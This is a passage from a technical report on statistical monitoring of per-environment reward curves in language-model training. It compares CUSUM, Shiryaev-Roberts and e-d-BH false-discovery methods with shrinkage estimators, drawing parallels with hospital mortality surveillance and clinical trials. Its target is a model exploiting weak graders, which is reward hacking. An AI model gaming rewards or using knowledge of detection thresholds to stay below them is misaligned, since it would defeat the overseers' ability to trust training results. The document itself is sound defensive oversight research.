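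The average run length is at least exp(b) if the alarm goes off when W passes b, and at least A if it goes off when R passes A. Setting b to 6.9 or A to 1,000 therefore guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 steps, and neither chart in the table is close to its threshold. CUSUM has the shortest delay in the worst case, which is a change at the first step. In Halme and Koivunen's simulation, Shiryaev-Roberts was faster for most later changes. That suits a training run, because the model usually needs time to discover an exploit.

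### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that a finite average run length, however long, conflicts with control of the false discovery rate (FDR). If the average run length is finite, a monitor that runs for long enough is certain to raise an alarm even when no curve ever changes. A team that stops at that alarm has only false flags, so its FDR and family-wise error rate are both 1. Increasing the average run length to 10,000 steps only delays that alarm.

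They therefore propose to measure error relative to how long the team was prepared to wait. Let τ be the step at which the team reports its flags. The team may choose τ by any rule that uses only the data so far, such as stopping at the first flag or at the third, as long as the expected wait E[τ] is finite. The error over patience is the largest possible value of

(FDR at step τ) / E[τ]

over all such rules and all possible times at which the curves might change. If this ratio is at most α, a team that waits 200 steps on average has an FDR of at most 200α. A team can thus start from the FDR it will accept, q, and the length of the run, H, and set α = q/H.

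The e-d-BH method achieves this by applying the e-BH rule to statistics called e-detectors. An e-detector M is never negative, and its expected value for an unchanged curve at any reporting time τ is at most E[τ]. One example is the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, which is like the total held by a gambler who stakes a new dollar at each step on a change starting there and leaves all earlier winnings in play. If nothing has changed, no bet has an expected profit, so the gambler's expected total is at most the number of dollars staked. CUSUM in its product form, exp(W) without the reset to zero, keeps only the largest of these bets, so it is also an e-detector.

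At each step, e-d-BH ranks the K statistics and flags the top r curves, where r is the largest rank at which the statistic is at least K/(αr). As in the proof for e-BH, the fraction of flags that are false is at most α/K times the sum of M over the unchanged curves. The expected M of each unchanged curve is now at most E[τ] instead of 1, so the FDR is at most αE[τ]. Dividing by E[τ] gives the bound on error over patience. The curves still don't have to be independent.

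A stricter version, e-d-Bonferroni, requires every flagged curve to reach K/α. It limits the expected number of false alarms the way e-d-BH limits the FDR. The two methods require the same evidence to flag an exploit in only one environment. Dandapanthula and Ramdas's guarantees cover the curves above the threshold at the time of the report, not every curve that crossed it earlier. If a team uses e-d-Bonferroni with a fixed run length, it can also add up the curves' separate chances of ever crossing the threshold to show that the chance of any false alarm in the whole run is below 5%.

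### The threshold for a 200-step run

For the worked example with q = 5%, α is 0.05/200, or 0.00025, and the threshold for the 147 reward curves is 588,000/r, 200 times the 2,940 that a single look requires. Evidence multiplies from step to step, so if it doubled at every step after a change, the factor of 200 would add fewer than eight steps. Testing all 441 curves separately would raise the threshold to 1,764,000/r, but a team can keep the lower threshold by averaging the three statistics of each environment, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector.

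If the team checks the curves only once, 12 perfect groups in a row are enough to flag an environment whose mean reward without an exploit is at most 0.5. A Shiryaev-Roberts statistic with a threshold that covers the whole run needs 19 perfect groups, or about 14 steps instead of nine, but it lets the team check at every step and stop whenever it likes.

The average run length under this setting is at least 1/α, or 4,000 steps. The bound on error over patience also covers runs where some environments have changed. If at most two environments ever change, at least three of any five flags must be false, so the expected wait for five simultaneous flags is at least 0.6/α, or 2,400 steps.

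These thresholds come from general bounds, and simulation can sometimes justify lower ones. In a test with 50 streams of normally distributed data and a suspected rise of 0.4 standard deviations, Dandapanthula and Ramdas needed a CUSUM threshold of only about 2,400 for an average run length near 1,000, while the general bound would have required 50,000. The difference was much smaller for Shiryaev-Roberts, about 37,000 against 50,000. But a team that simulates its thresholds has to know the noise in its curves well, and the result applies only to the kind of error it simulated.

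A run without a fixed end needs a different approach, because the permitted FDR grows with the expected wait. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show how to keep the FDR at 5% forever by giving later starting points less weight. With their example weights, 1/(j(j + 1)) for a start at step j, the evidence from a change at step 150 would have to reach about 67 million on its own, compared with 588,000 for a run of known length.

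### Conditions on the evidence

The guarantee holds only if each new factor Lₜ has an expected value of at most 1 for an unchanged curve, given everything the team already knows from all the curves. Dandapanthula and Ramdas illustrate this with two streams, where the second always shows the next reading of the first. A team that watches both can use that reading to decide when to report, which the first stream's chart doesn't account for. Something similar could happen in training if policy KL arrives as soon as a rollout ends but a slow grader returns the reward one step later. A spike in policy KL could then help the team predict the next reward reading.

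Errors in the baseline are a more common problem. If the true mean is m standard errors above the baseline, log L averages δ(m − δ/2). In the worked example, a chart designed for a rise of 0.2 therefore tends to fall only while the true pass rate is less than 0.1 above the baseline. If ordinary learning lifts the pass rate further, the chart climbs until it raises an alarm. An environment that follows the run average from 0.40 to 0.50 would reach that 0.1 margin by the end of the run if the team never updated its baseline.

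Smaller errors also weaken the guarantee. When the pass rate is 0.05 above the baseline, a typical chart still falls, but each step's factor has an expected value of 1.11 instead of 1. Over 50 steps this compounds to about 170, which uses up most of the factor of 200 that the threshold includes to allow for repeated looks.

Factors that use less information about the noise are safer in some ways. For data with occasional extreme readings, Dandapanthula and Ramdas use a factor of 1.5 for a reading above zero and 0.5 for one below, so a single outlier can't produce much evidence. This factor requires noise symmetric around zero, but rewards near the end of their scale are not symmetric. At a 95% pass rate, about 84% of groups are perfect and therefore above the mean, so the factor would have an expected value of 1.34 even with no exploit.

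### Simulations with 100 streams

Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested their methods on 100 independent streams of normally distributed data over 400 steps. In one setting nothing changed. In another, ten streams rose by half a standard deviation at step 101. This is a little less than the shift in the worked example, where the 0.2 exploit moves a reading by 0.64 standard errors. They aimed for 5% and repeated each setting 4,000 times.

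Uncorrected charts, which allowed for the 400 steps but not for the 100 streams, raised at least one false alarm in 97% of the runs without a change, compared with 3% for e-d-BH. Each uncorrected chart performed as intended, since a 3.4% chance of a false alarm per chart is enough to produce at least one among 100 charts 97% of the time.

The correction slowed detection. Uncorrected charts took an average of 61 steps after the change to flag eight of the ten changed streams together, compared with 85 for e-d-BH and 104 for e-d-Bonferroni. When 50 streams changed, flagging 80% of them took 68 steps without correction, 77 with e-d-BH and 112 with e-d-Bonferroni. The advantage of e-d-BH over e-d-Bonferroni comes entirely from several streams changing together, because each flag lowers the threshold for the next. A run with several weak graders might therefore benefit if the exploits overlap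 in time, but a run with only one exploit would not.

These streams matched the assumed distributions exactly, and the charts used the true size of the rise. Anyone monitoring a real run has to guess both. In further tests with heavy-tailed noise and a correlation of 0.5 between streams, the sign-based factors kept the FDR well below 5%, so dependence between curves does not seem to be the main danger.

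### What other methods guarantee

*Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (Gandy and Lau, 2012) describes a method that controls the FDR at each step separately. For each stream, it calculates the probability that the CUSUM chart would be at least as high by that step if nothing had changed, then applies BH to these p-values. The guarantee assumes independent streams and known distributions before the change. Gandy and Lau designed the charts for settings such as hospitals, which can't close whenever a chart raises an alarm. The charts therefore keep running after an alarm, and an upper limit lets them come down quickly once a stream returns to normal. In the paper's example, a stream was abnormal from step 20 to step 60. The chart with a limit signalled from step 33 to 66, while one without a limit went on until step 86. Charts like these would help a training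 team see whether repairing a grader has worked.

In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulations, the FDR depended heavily on when the team reported. With no changes and a 5% level, Gandy and Lau's method stayed close to that level at fixed steps, with an FDR of 5.1% at step 100, 5.4% at step 200 and 4.7% at step 400. At the first alarm, however, the FDR was 91%. Lowering the level to 0.05/400 reduced the FDR at the first alarm to 0.4%, but made the method slower than e-d-BH.

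Bayesian methods start from a prior, an assumed probability that a stream will change at each step, and update it with every reading. Lu, Chen and Li (2022), in *Optimal Parallel Sequential Change Detection under Generalized Performance Measures*, flag the largest set of streams whose average probability of being unchanged is within a limit, such as 5%. They assume that the streams change independently, at times drawn from a known prior, and they stop observing a stream once they flag it. One application they discuss is a pool of exam questions, where the change is a question leaking to the public. Removing an environment after its answers leak would be much the same.

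MD-FDR, another Bayesian method, by Chen, Zhang and Poor, has a stricter threshold for flagging a single stream. With 100 streams and a 5% target, the probability that the stream is unchanged must be at most 0.05%. Both methods guarantee a low FDR only on average over the prior. Dandapanthula and Ramdas used a prior in which half the streams never change and the rest change after 100 steps on average. The table compares each method's first report, with 3,000 runs per setting. The delay counts only runs without an earlier report, and the report may still be a false alarm.

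| Method | FDR, no changes | FDR, ten changes at step 101 | Delay in steps | FDR, ten changes at step 251 | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 2.7% | 0.5% | 41 | 1.6% | 41 |
| Gandy and Lau, 5% at each step | 91% | 65% | 19 | 83% | 20 |
| Gandy and Lau, 0.05/400 at each step | 0.4% | 0.3% | 51 | 0.6% | 52 |
| MD-FDR | 2.9% | 1.1% | 39 | 2.3% | 47 |
| Lu and colleagues | 95% | 75% | 15 | 92% | 22 |

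Lu and colleagues' method failed here because its prior was wrong. Under that prior, half of the streams would change, so the method needed little evidence to flag one. When the changes followed the prior, its FDR was 3.8%, within the target, and it reported 26 steps after the first change, compared with 53 for e-d-BH. Training teams rarely have a prior they can trust this much. The 60 environments with answer leaks indicate how common weak graders are, but not how often or when the model learns to exploit them.

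Lee, Chen and Li (2025), in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*, use a method called SHEREF. It divides each Shiryaev-Roberts statistic by the number of steps so far, which turns it into an e-value, and then applies e-BH. Like Gandy and Lau's method, it controls the FDR at each fixed step, but it also allows dependence between streams and over time. It requires knowing the distributions of the data before and after the change.

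SHEREF's threshold rises with time. For the 147 reward curves, it is 147,000/r at step 50 and reaches e-d-BH's threshold of 588,000/r only at step 200, so SHEREF is faster during a run of fixed length. In the 100-stream test, SHEREF took 77 steps to flag eight of the ten changed streams, against 85 for e-d-BH. It raised a false alarm in 5.9% of the runs without a change, close to the target, although its guarantee doesn't cover a report at the first alarm. In an open-ended run the threshold would keep rising, and Halme and Koivunen warn that such methods can be very slow to detect late changes. SHEREF suits a team that reviews its curves at scheduled steps, but e-d-BH is better for acting on a flag as soon as it appears.

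SHEREF is also designed for streams with missing readings, as when environments join partway through training or receive no groups in some steps. A missing step leaves the statistic unchanged. The choice of which streams to observe may depend on past readings, but not on the reading about to arrive. A sampler like Avalon's meets this condition because it uses rewards from earlier steps. A filter that drops groups with equal rewards violates it, because whether a reading is recorded then depends on the rewards being measured.

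Lee and colleagues simulated 100 active sensors at a time, replacing each flagged sensor with a new one. With a 5% target, SHEREF's highest FDR at any step was only 0.5%. A boosted version reached 4.5% and cut the total delay across all sensors from 547 to 311 steps. Its guarantee requires readings that are independent over time and positively dependent across sensors.

### Death rates in hospitals and family practices

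English hospitals have used CUSUM charts to monitor deaths since 2007, through a national system run by Imperial College London. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. The system has a separate chart for each of 122 diagnoses and procedures at each of about 135 hospital trusts, or some 16,500 charts. Each chart compares deaths with the number expected from the patients' age, other illnesses and similar factors. The charts that raised alerts averaged about 45 admissions and two expected deaths per month.

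The designers set each chart's threshold for a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year because they feared frequent false alarms would erode confidence in the system. With so many charts, this still allows about 17 false alarms a year. Between January 2011 and November 2013, the system generated 255 alerts, of which chance could explain up to 49, or 19%. In the worked example, the same 0.1% chance for each of the 441 curves would give 0.44 false alarms per run. The e-d-Bonferroni threshold allows each curve about a ninth of that chance.

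The 19% estimate assumes that hospitals have the same underlying death rate after adjusting for differences in their patients. If some hospitals have permanently higher rates, their charts cross the threshold by chance more often, and more of the alerts are false. The same problem arises in training when the baseline is slightly too low for some environments.

People review each alert before a letter goes out. The team at Imperial withholds alerts based on fewer than five expected deaths and repeats within nine months. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) followed 204 alerts to the national regulator, which pursued 154 of them. Hospitals found care they could improve in 69% of these cases, and in 25% they thought the failings might have affected patients. These figures are encouraging for a statistical alarm, but the study had no comparison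 group, and a careful review of medical records might find something to improve in a hospital without an alert. The system is also slow, with a median of 15 weeks between crossing the threshold and the letter.

A reward curve that has just triggered an alarm is likely to fall even if repairing the grader has no effect, because extreme readings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. This tendency, called regression to the mean, may also have affected hospital death rates after alerts. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues estimate that the risk of death, relative to the expected level, fell by 61% in the nine months after an alert, but much of the fall came before the hospital could have received the letter and acted on it. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves, but part of the fall could be regression to the mean. The team should therefore compare readings after the repair with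 the level before the suspected exploit, not with the peak that triggered the alarm.

Family practices are much smaller than hospitals, and monitoring them works less well. After the family doctor Harold Shipman was found to have murdered many of his patients, Guthrie, Love and colleagues (2008) modelled whether charts of death rates could detect such a killer within three years. CUSUM charts were the most sensitive type they tried, but they reliably had a better than 50% chance of detection only when a doctor caused ten excess deaths a year, and they produced multiple false alarms, at a rate above 15%. The researchers conclude that monitoring can at best be a backstop, and recommend better checks on individual deaths, such as reformed death certification and coroner systems.

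## Pulling each environment's estimate toward the run average

An environment that receives only one or two groups per step has too little data for a reliable estimate of its own. Shrinkage uses data from the rest of the run to compensate, pulling each environment's noisy estimate toward the run average on the assumption that environments mostly change together. This makes the estimates more accurate on average. But an exploit makes one environment change differently from the others, so shrinkage also hides part of the change that an engineer is looking for.

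### A weighted average

Suppose an environment's mean reward has truly changed by θ since its baseline period, and the team observes a change of y with standard error s. Across environments, the true changes scatter around the run average μ with a standard deviation of t. This is a hierarchical model, so called because it has two levels: environments vary around the run average, and readings vary around each environment's true value. In the normal version, both levels follow bell curves:

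θ ~ Normal(μ, t²)

y ~ Normal(θ, s²)

Consider an estimate that gives weight w to the environment's own data and 1 − w to the run average, or wy + (1 − w)μ. Noise in y adds w²s² to its expected squared error, and the environment's real difference from the run average adds (1 − w)²t². The sum is smallest when ws² = (1 − w)t², which gives

w = t²/(t² + s²)

In the normal model, this estimate is also the mean of the posterior distribution, which describes what the team should believe about θ after seeing y. The posterior standard deviation is s√w.

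In the worked example, s is 0.31 for a single step. If t, the spread of true changes between environments, is 0.05, then w is 0.0025/0.0986, or about 0.025. An environment whose reward jumps 0.5 above the run average is therefore estimated at only 0.013 above it. Pooling 40 steps reduces s to 0.049 and raises w to 0.51, so the estimate keeps about half of any jump. These figures assume independent readings and a baseline the team knows exactly.

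The run average's influence can also be expressed as an amount of data, which Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019) call a prior effective sample size in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*. For a normal model, it is s²/t², which is about 38 steps here. After n steps, the environment's own data has a weight of n/(n + 38), which reaches only 0.84 by the end of a 200-step run.

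At a single step, the shrunken estimate has a typical error of 0.049, compared with 0.31 for the raw reading. But assigning every environment the run average would give 0.050, so the single reading adds almost nothing. Shrinkage is most useful when the raw estimate and the run average are about equally accurate. At 40 steps, their typical errors are 0.049 and 0.050, and a weighted average of the two estimates has a typical error of 0.035.

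### Estimating the spread between environments

The team doesn't know t in advance but can estimate it from how much the readings differ. The observed changes have a variance of t² + s² across environments, because real differences and noise both contribute. Subtracting s² from the observed variance gives an estimate of t², which the team sets to zero if it is negative. Estimating the upper level of the model from the same data is called empirical Bayes.

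The James-Stein estimator does almost the same thing in one formula. For K environments with equal standard errors and an average change of ȳ, the version that shrinks toward the average is

estimate for k = ȳ + [1 − (K − 3)s²/Σ(yⱼ − ȳ)²] × (yₖ − ȳ)

The fraction estimates s²/(t² + s²), the weight on the run average. James and Stein's original 1961 version shrinks toward a fixed point. With three or more means, it has a lower expected total squared error than the raw averages, whatever the true values are, a result that *Cluster-Seeking James-Stein Estimators* (2016) calls surprising. Efron and Morris reviewed it as an empirical Bayes method in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (1975). Shrinking toward the average of the data requires at least four means, according to *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2020), and any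 run in this field easily meets that condition.

One step doesn't provide enough data to estimate t reliably. With 147 environments and normal noise, the observed variance at one step is 0.0986, with a standard error of about 0.012. That error is nearly five times the t² of 0.0025 that the team wants to isolate. In about 40% of steps, the estimate of t² would be zero and every environment would get the run average. After 40 steps, the estimate of t typically falls between 0.044 and 0.055, which is good enough.

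The noise level must also be accurate. If the team treats all the rollouts as independent, it understates s by a factor of almost three and attributes the excess scatter to real differences between environments. At 40 steps, the weight on each environment's own data would then be 0.94 instead of 0.51, and shrinkage would barely change the estimates.

Some training programs may soon include this calculation for another purpose. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compute advantages, comparing each reward with a weighted mixture of its own group's mean and the mean of the whole batch. The weights follow the same formula, but both means leave out the reward being compared so that the model update stays unbiased. In the paper's tests, this reduced the variance of the updates by between 11% and 67%. The method pulls a group's mean less toward the batch mean when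 each task has more rollouts. With 16 rollouts and a correlation r of 0.5, a group's mean would keep about 94% of the weight, because tasks differ greatly in difficulty. At one step, the change in an environment's reward gets only 2.5% of the weight, because these changes differ so little between environments. Model updates benefit from lower average error, but a monitor has a different goal.

### Small environments drop down the list

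When all environments have the same standard error, shrinkage multiplies each one's deviation from the run average by the same factor w. This preserves their ranking, so any threshold on the shrunken estimates flags the same environments as some threshold on the raw estimates. In the worked example, shrinkage therefore cannot separate exploits from noise any better than the raw curves do.

Shrinkage changes the ranking when environments have unequal amounts of data. An environment with a quarter of the usual share has an s of 0.098 after 40 steps, so its estimate keeps 21% of a jump, compared with 51% for a typical environment. Its jump has to be about 2.5 times as large to get the same shrunken estimate. *Making the cut* (2013), on ranking methods for large numbers of units, notes that ranking by posterior mean favours units with small variances. Ranking by raw estimates has the opposite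 fault, because environments with little data fill both ends of the list by chance.

One compromise is to rank environments by the probability that their true change exceeds some amount worth investigating. Suppose that amount is 0.15, and a typical environment and one with a quarter as much data both have a shrunken estimate of 0.06. The probability is 0.5% for the typical environment and 2.2% for the smaller one, because its true change is less certain. *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) studies such a rule combined with a limit on the false discovery rate, and notes that when variances differ, different ways of penalizing mistakes can select different units. A team therefore has to decide whether it wants to find the environments with the largest likely changes or those where a large change remains possible.

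### Model accuracy by topic

The closest evidence from language models concerns accuracy on small topics within a benchmark. Fogliato and colleagues tested four small models on datasets with 40 to more than 200 subgroups. They drew small samples, some with as few as 10 questions per subgroup, and used them to estimate each model's accuracy on every subgroup. They then compared the estimates with the model's accuracy on the full dataset, and repeated the process 1,000 times.

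Their empirical Bayes method predicts each subgroup's accuracy from features such as the text of the topic and the model's confidence, then shrinks the subgroup's estimate toward that prediction instead of a plain average. In practice, the predictions differed between models but hardly at all between topics for the same model, so each topic's estimate moved toward something like that model's overall accuracy.

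On multiple-choice questions, the mean squared error was on average about 30% lower than with direct averages and 20% lower than with the predictions alone. The 30% reduction makes the typical error about 16% smaller. Most of the benefit came from subgroups with 15 questions or fewer. The 95% confidence intervals were 20% narrower than those for direct averages, and most contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time.

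On text-generation tasks from the benchmark BIG-bench, shrinkage had a squared error 60% higher than that of direct averages, because the predictions were poor and the direct averages were already precise. The coverage figures are also averages over subgroups, so the intervals could still regularly miss the true values for the few subgroups where a model does unusually well or badly, which would include an exploited environment.

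### One subgroup without benefit

Clinical trials offer a more direct test, because their statisticians look for a subgroup of patients that responds differently from the rest. In *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups*, Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues (2024) simulated trials with 1,000 patients and 25 overlapping subgroups. In one scenario, the treatment lowered the rate of disease progression or death by about a third in most subgroups and had no effect in one, which contained 30% of the patients. The researchers counted how often that subgroup had the least favourable estimate.

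This happened in 51% of the simulated trials without shrinkage, but in only 20% with ridge regression. Ridge penalizes each subgroup's deviation in proportion to its square, which has the same effect as a normal prior, so it shrinks the largest deviations most. A horseshoe prior, which has a tall spike at zero and very heavy tails, found the right subgroup 65% of the time. It shrinks small deviations almost to nothing but leaves a few large ones mostly intact.

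Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) later reran the scenario with several Bayesian methods in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*. All of their main methods identified the subgroup more often than the raw estimates did, between 63% and 67% of the time. Even a normal prior in a model of all subgroups at once identified it 62% of the time. Ridge uses a single penalty strength chosen by cross-validation, while the Bayesian models average over a range of strengths, which may explain much of the difference. The 20% result is therefore a warning about one way of setting the amount of shrinkage and doesn't prove that a normal prior must fail.

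However, in the subgroup without benefit, nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect only 73% to 93% of the time with shrinkage, compared with 95% without it, because the estimates moved toward the benefit seen in other subgroups. The same paper's case study uses the lymphoma trial GALLIUM, where low-risk patients did worse on the new treatment. Their hazard ratio was 1.17, based on 40 events, and values above 1 mean harm. Shrinkage moved the estimate to between 0.68 and 0.89, depending on the prior, which suggested a benefit in every case. Nobody can tell from these data whether shrinkage removed noise or hid a real harm.

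The higher success rates also depend on the sizes of the subgroups, which ranged from 15% to 80% of the patients. Without shrinkage, a small subgroup often has the worst estimate by chance. Shrinkage pulls the estimates of small subgroups furthest toward the average, so a real exception in a subgroup of moderate size is more likely to rank worst. If all environments have equal shares of a run, shrinkage can't change the ranking and this advantage disappears. If the exploit is in a small environment, shrinkage makes it harder to find. The simulations also always contained an exception, whereas a monitor must first decide whether there is one.

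Shrinkage has a clearer advantage once a team has picked out an extreme estimate, because it allows for regression to the mean. In the 2026 simulations, the raw estimate for the worst-looking subgroup was too pessimistic by an average of 0.29 on the log hazard ratio scale. With shrinkage, the average error was between −0.08 and 0.11. A shrunken estimate therefore gives a reasonable idea of how much of a flagged rise is real.

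### When the outlier is the target

Under a normal prior with a t of 0.05, an exploit that adds 0.2 is a four-standard-deviation event, and a true rise that large should occur in about one environment in 30,000. Shrinkage therefore removes much of the observed rise as if it were noise. After 40 steps, the estimated rise in such an environment averages 0.10. Its typical error is also 0.10, twice that of the raw estimate, although shrinkage reduces the typical error across the run from 0.049 to 0.035.

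The James-Stein guarantee covers only the total error, so a method can estimate 146 ordinary environments better and still be worse at finding the remaining one. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) points out that the guarantee does not apply to individual parameters, and that the estimator does much worse than raw averages for parameters far from most of the others. A textbook chapter, *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, separates Stein's theory, which concerns estimation, from a branch of empirical Bayes due to Robbins that also allows hypothesis testing. Looking for a rare exploit falls mainly under Robbins's branch.

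Health authorities have argued for years over the same problem when deciding how to flag bad hospitals and clinics. *High-Dimensional Fixed Effects Profiling Models and Applications in End-Stage Kidney Disease Patients* (Nguyen, Qian and colleagues, 2023) reviews the dispute for more than 6,000 American dialysis facilities. Random-effects models, which shrink each facility's estimate toward the overall average, have a lower average error. Fixed-effects models, which estimate each facility separately, have smaller errors for exceptionally good or bad facilities. In simulations, they also detected more of the truly bad ones. When patients' risk factors were highly correlated, the detection rate fell by about 42% with fixed effects and 80% with random effects.

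Part of this gap may come from a stricter test, because a shrunken estimate needs a larger raw deviation before its interval excludes the average. *Statistical profiling of hospital performance using acute coronary syndrome mortality* also found that random-effects models flagged fewer hospitals as unusual. A fair comparison would adjust the thresholds until both methods raised equally many false alarms. If every environment had the same amount of data, both methods would then flag the same environments. A team that applies its usual threshold to shrunken curves may not notice how much stricter that threshold has become.

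### Priors that spare outliers

One response to this objection is to use a prior that allows for occasional large changes. Student's t distribution has heavier tails than a normal distribution, and Neuenschwander and colleagues note that its influence fades as the data conflict with it more strongly. A mixture prior allows for large changes more explicitly. For example, it could assume that changes have a standard deviation of 0.05 in 99% of environments and 0.3 in the other 1%. The posterior then includes the probability that an environment belongs to the second group, which a normal prior can't provide.

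Another option is to use limited-translation estimators, which keep each shrunken estimate within a fixed distance of its raw value. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* describes these estimators. The table compares these options with a normal prior for three observed rises above the run average.

| Observed rise | Steps pooled | Normal prior | Mixture prior | Normal prior, shift limited to one standard error |
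|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The mixture prior makes little difference at one step, since a jump of 0.5 is only 1.6 standard errors and noise can explain it. At 40 steps, the prior barely pulls a rise of 0.3 toward the average, because the probability that the environment is one of the unusual 1% is 93%. For a rise of 0.2, that probability is 10%, but it would be 55% if the team had assumed that 10% of environments were unusual. The estimate for the most realistic exploit therefore depends on a number the team has to guess, because a run contains too few known exploits to estimate it. A large genuine improvement in skill also counts as unusual. If the model assumes normal noise, so does a spike from an environment whose pass rate is near zero.

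Limiting the shift avoids the need to guess how common exploits are, but it makes the estimates noisier. With one step of data, the limit applies to about 46 of the 147 environments, most of which have just had a lucky or unlucky group, and the typical error rises from 0.049 to 0.13. With 40 steps, the typical error rises only from 0.035 to 0.036, while the error for an environment with a 0.2 exploit falls from 0.10 to 0.07. A limit is therefore a sensible default for a dashboard that displays averages over many steps.

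A team can also shrink each environment toward similar ones instead of the whole run. *Sharp regret bounds for empirical Bayes and compound decision problems* (2021) illustrates the benefit with ten numbers, five near 0 and five near 10. With a noise variance of 1, shrinking all ten toward their common average moves each only 3% of the way, because the gap between the clusters makes the overall spread large. Shrinking each cluster toward its own average moves the numbers 16% of the way in the first cluster and 62% in the second. The target can also be a forecast from other data. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) describes a long line of work that shrinks estimates toward an informative but biased predictor.

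Small families, however, give poor estimates of the spread. With ten environments, the estimated variance has a standard error of about 47% of its value, compared with 12% for 147 environments. Environments in a family that share a grader can also share its defect. If half of a family's environments have the same exploit, shrinkage pulls the estimates for the exploited and unexploited environments toward each other, and the family appears to have improved, with no obvious outlier.

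None of these methods improves the ranking when all environments have equal data and the same target. A heavier tail or a limit changes the size of the estimates, but a larger rise still gets a larger estimate. Only a different target, such as a family average, adds information about which rises are surprising.

### Shrinkage in place of a multiple-testing correction

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a good hierarchical model makes corrections such as Bonferroni unnecessary. They start by rejecting the usual null hypothesis. In most social research, they say, no effect is exactly zero, so the errors that matter are getting an effect's sign wrong or badly misjudging its size. A correction leaves each estimate in place and widens its interval. A hierarchical model moves the estimates toward each other, which makes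 a difference between two of them less significant by a factor of

1/√(1 + s²/t²)

This factor equals √w. It is close to 0 when the real differences are small compared with the noise, so almost nothing is significant, and close to 1 when they are large, so the model barely corrects.

Their main demonstration uses an old study of coaching for a college admission test in eight schools. The largest raw estimate was 28 points, with a standard error of 15, and the hierarchical model reduced it to 11. They then simulated 1,000 similar studies with true effects that varied by 5 points and compared all 28 pairs of schools in each. The classical method found at least one significant difference in 47% of the studies, and only 63% of its significant differences had the right sign. The hierarchical model found at least one in 5% of the studies, and 89% of its significant differences had the right sign.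 Another example used test scores from American states, where real differences were large. There, the hierarchical model made more confident comparisons than a method that controlled the false discovery rate.

*Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) supports the argument with simulations of up to ten outcomes. Its hierarchical model used a posterior probability threshold of 98.5% regardless of the number of outcomes. The family-wise error rate fell as outcomes were added, because each one improved the model's estimate of how much the effects varied.

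Whether the argument applies to a training run depends on what the environments have in common. Gelman and colleagues require the effects to be exchangeable, meaning that nobody has reason beforehand to expect a larger effect in one place than in another. A team that knows which graders are weak, or which environments were just added, has such reasons and would have to include them in the model. Gelman and colleagues also accept that effects of exactly zero can make sense in genetics, where there may be a few real effects and a vast number of zeros. A training run is similar in that exploits are rare, but all environments share one set of weights, so probably none of them stays exactly the same.

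In the 20-step comparison from earlier sections, the standard error is about 0.10, so w is 0.21. For a 95% posterior probability that an environment has risen more than the run average, its raw rise must reach 3.6 standard errors, slightly more than the 3.4 that Bonferroni requires. Shrinkage therefore replaces the Bonferroni correction here, but it lowers the chance of flagging the 0.2 exploit from 8% to about 5%.

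With 40 steps pooled and an accurately known baseline, the same rule requires only 2.3 standard errors. The table compares it with two Bonferroni rules. The first accounts only for sampling noise, with a standard error of 0.049. The second also accounts for the ordinary differences between environments, which raises the standard deviation to √(0.049² + 0.05²), or 0.07. The exploit adds 0.2 to the value the environment would otherwise have had.

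| Rule | Rise required | Ordinary environments flagged, on average | Chance of flagging the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% posterior probability of an above-average rise | 0.11 | 7.8 | 89% |
| Bonferroni, sampling noise only | 0.17 | 1.3 | 68% |
| Bonferroni, sampling noise and ordinary differences | 0.24 | 0.05 | 29% |

The first rule works as Gelman and colleagues promise. Nearly all of the eight or so ordinary environments it flags really have risen more than average, so the flags are correct by the rule's own standard. But the model is just learning a little faster in those environments, and an engineer who investigates them will find no exploit. The Bonferroni rule that accounts only for sampling noise has a milder form of the same fault, because it tests whether an environment differs from the average at all. Only the last rule tests whether the rise is unusual for an environment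 without an exploit, and it misses most exploits of this size.

All three rules rank the environments identically, so the higher detection rates come entirely from accepting more flags. Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019) similarly conclude in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* that borrowing outside data typically can't increase a trial's power if the researchers insist on strict control of false positives.

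The hierarchical model is still worth fitting because the last rule uses its estimate of t. The model estimates how much environments normally differ, and the team tests the unshrunken readings against that estimate. Nguyen and colleagues mention a related approach that dialysis researchers developed to allow for variation between facilities that the facilities can't control.

With a t of 0.05, the last rule flags only rises of at least 0.17, however many steps the team pools. Comparing an environment with similar ones can lower that threshold. If changes within a family of ten environments differ by only 0.025, and the team compares each environment with the average of the other nine, the chance of flagging the exploit after 40 steps rises from 29% to about 50%.

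## How soon an exploit in one environment can be detected

How many steps a team must pool before flagging an exploit depends on how much evidence it requires and how much each step provides.

### The lower bound on delay

CUSUM charts and e-detectors accumulate log evidence, and the average that one step adds after a change is the information per step, I. A reading z standard errors above the baseline adds δz − δ²/2. If the suspected rise of δ standard errors is real, z averages δ, so I is δ²/2. When the mean reward rises by d and one step's reading has a standard error of s, δ equals d/s, and therefore

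I = d²/(2s²)

A chart that raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio passes A has to collect log A in total, so

detection delay ≈ log A / I

Because s² is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts, I grows in proportion to the environment's data.

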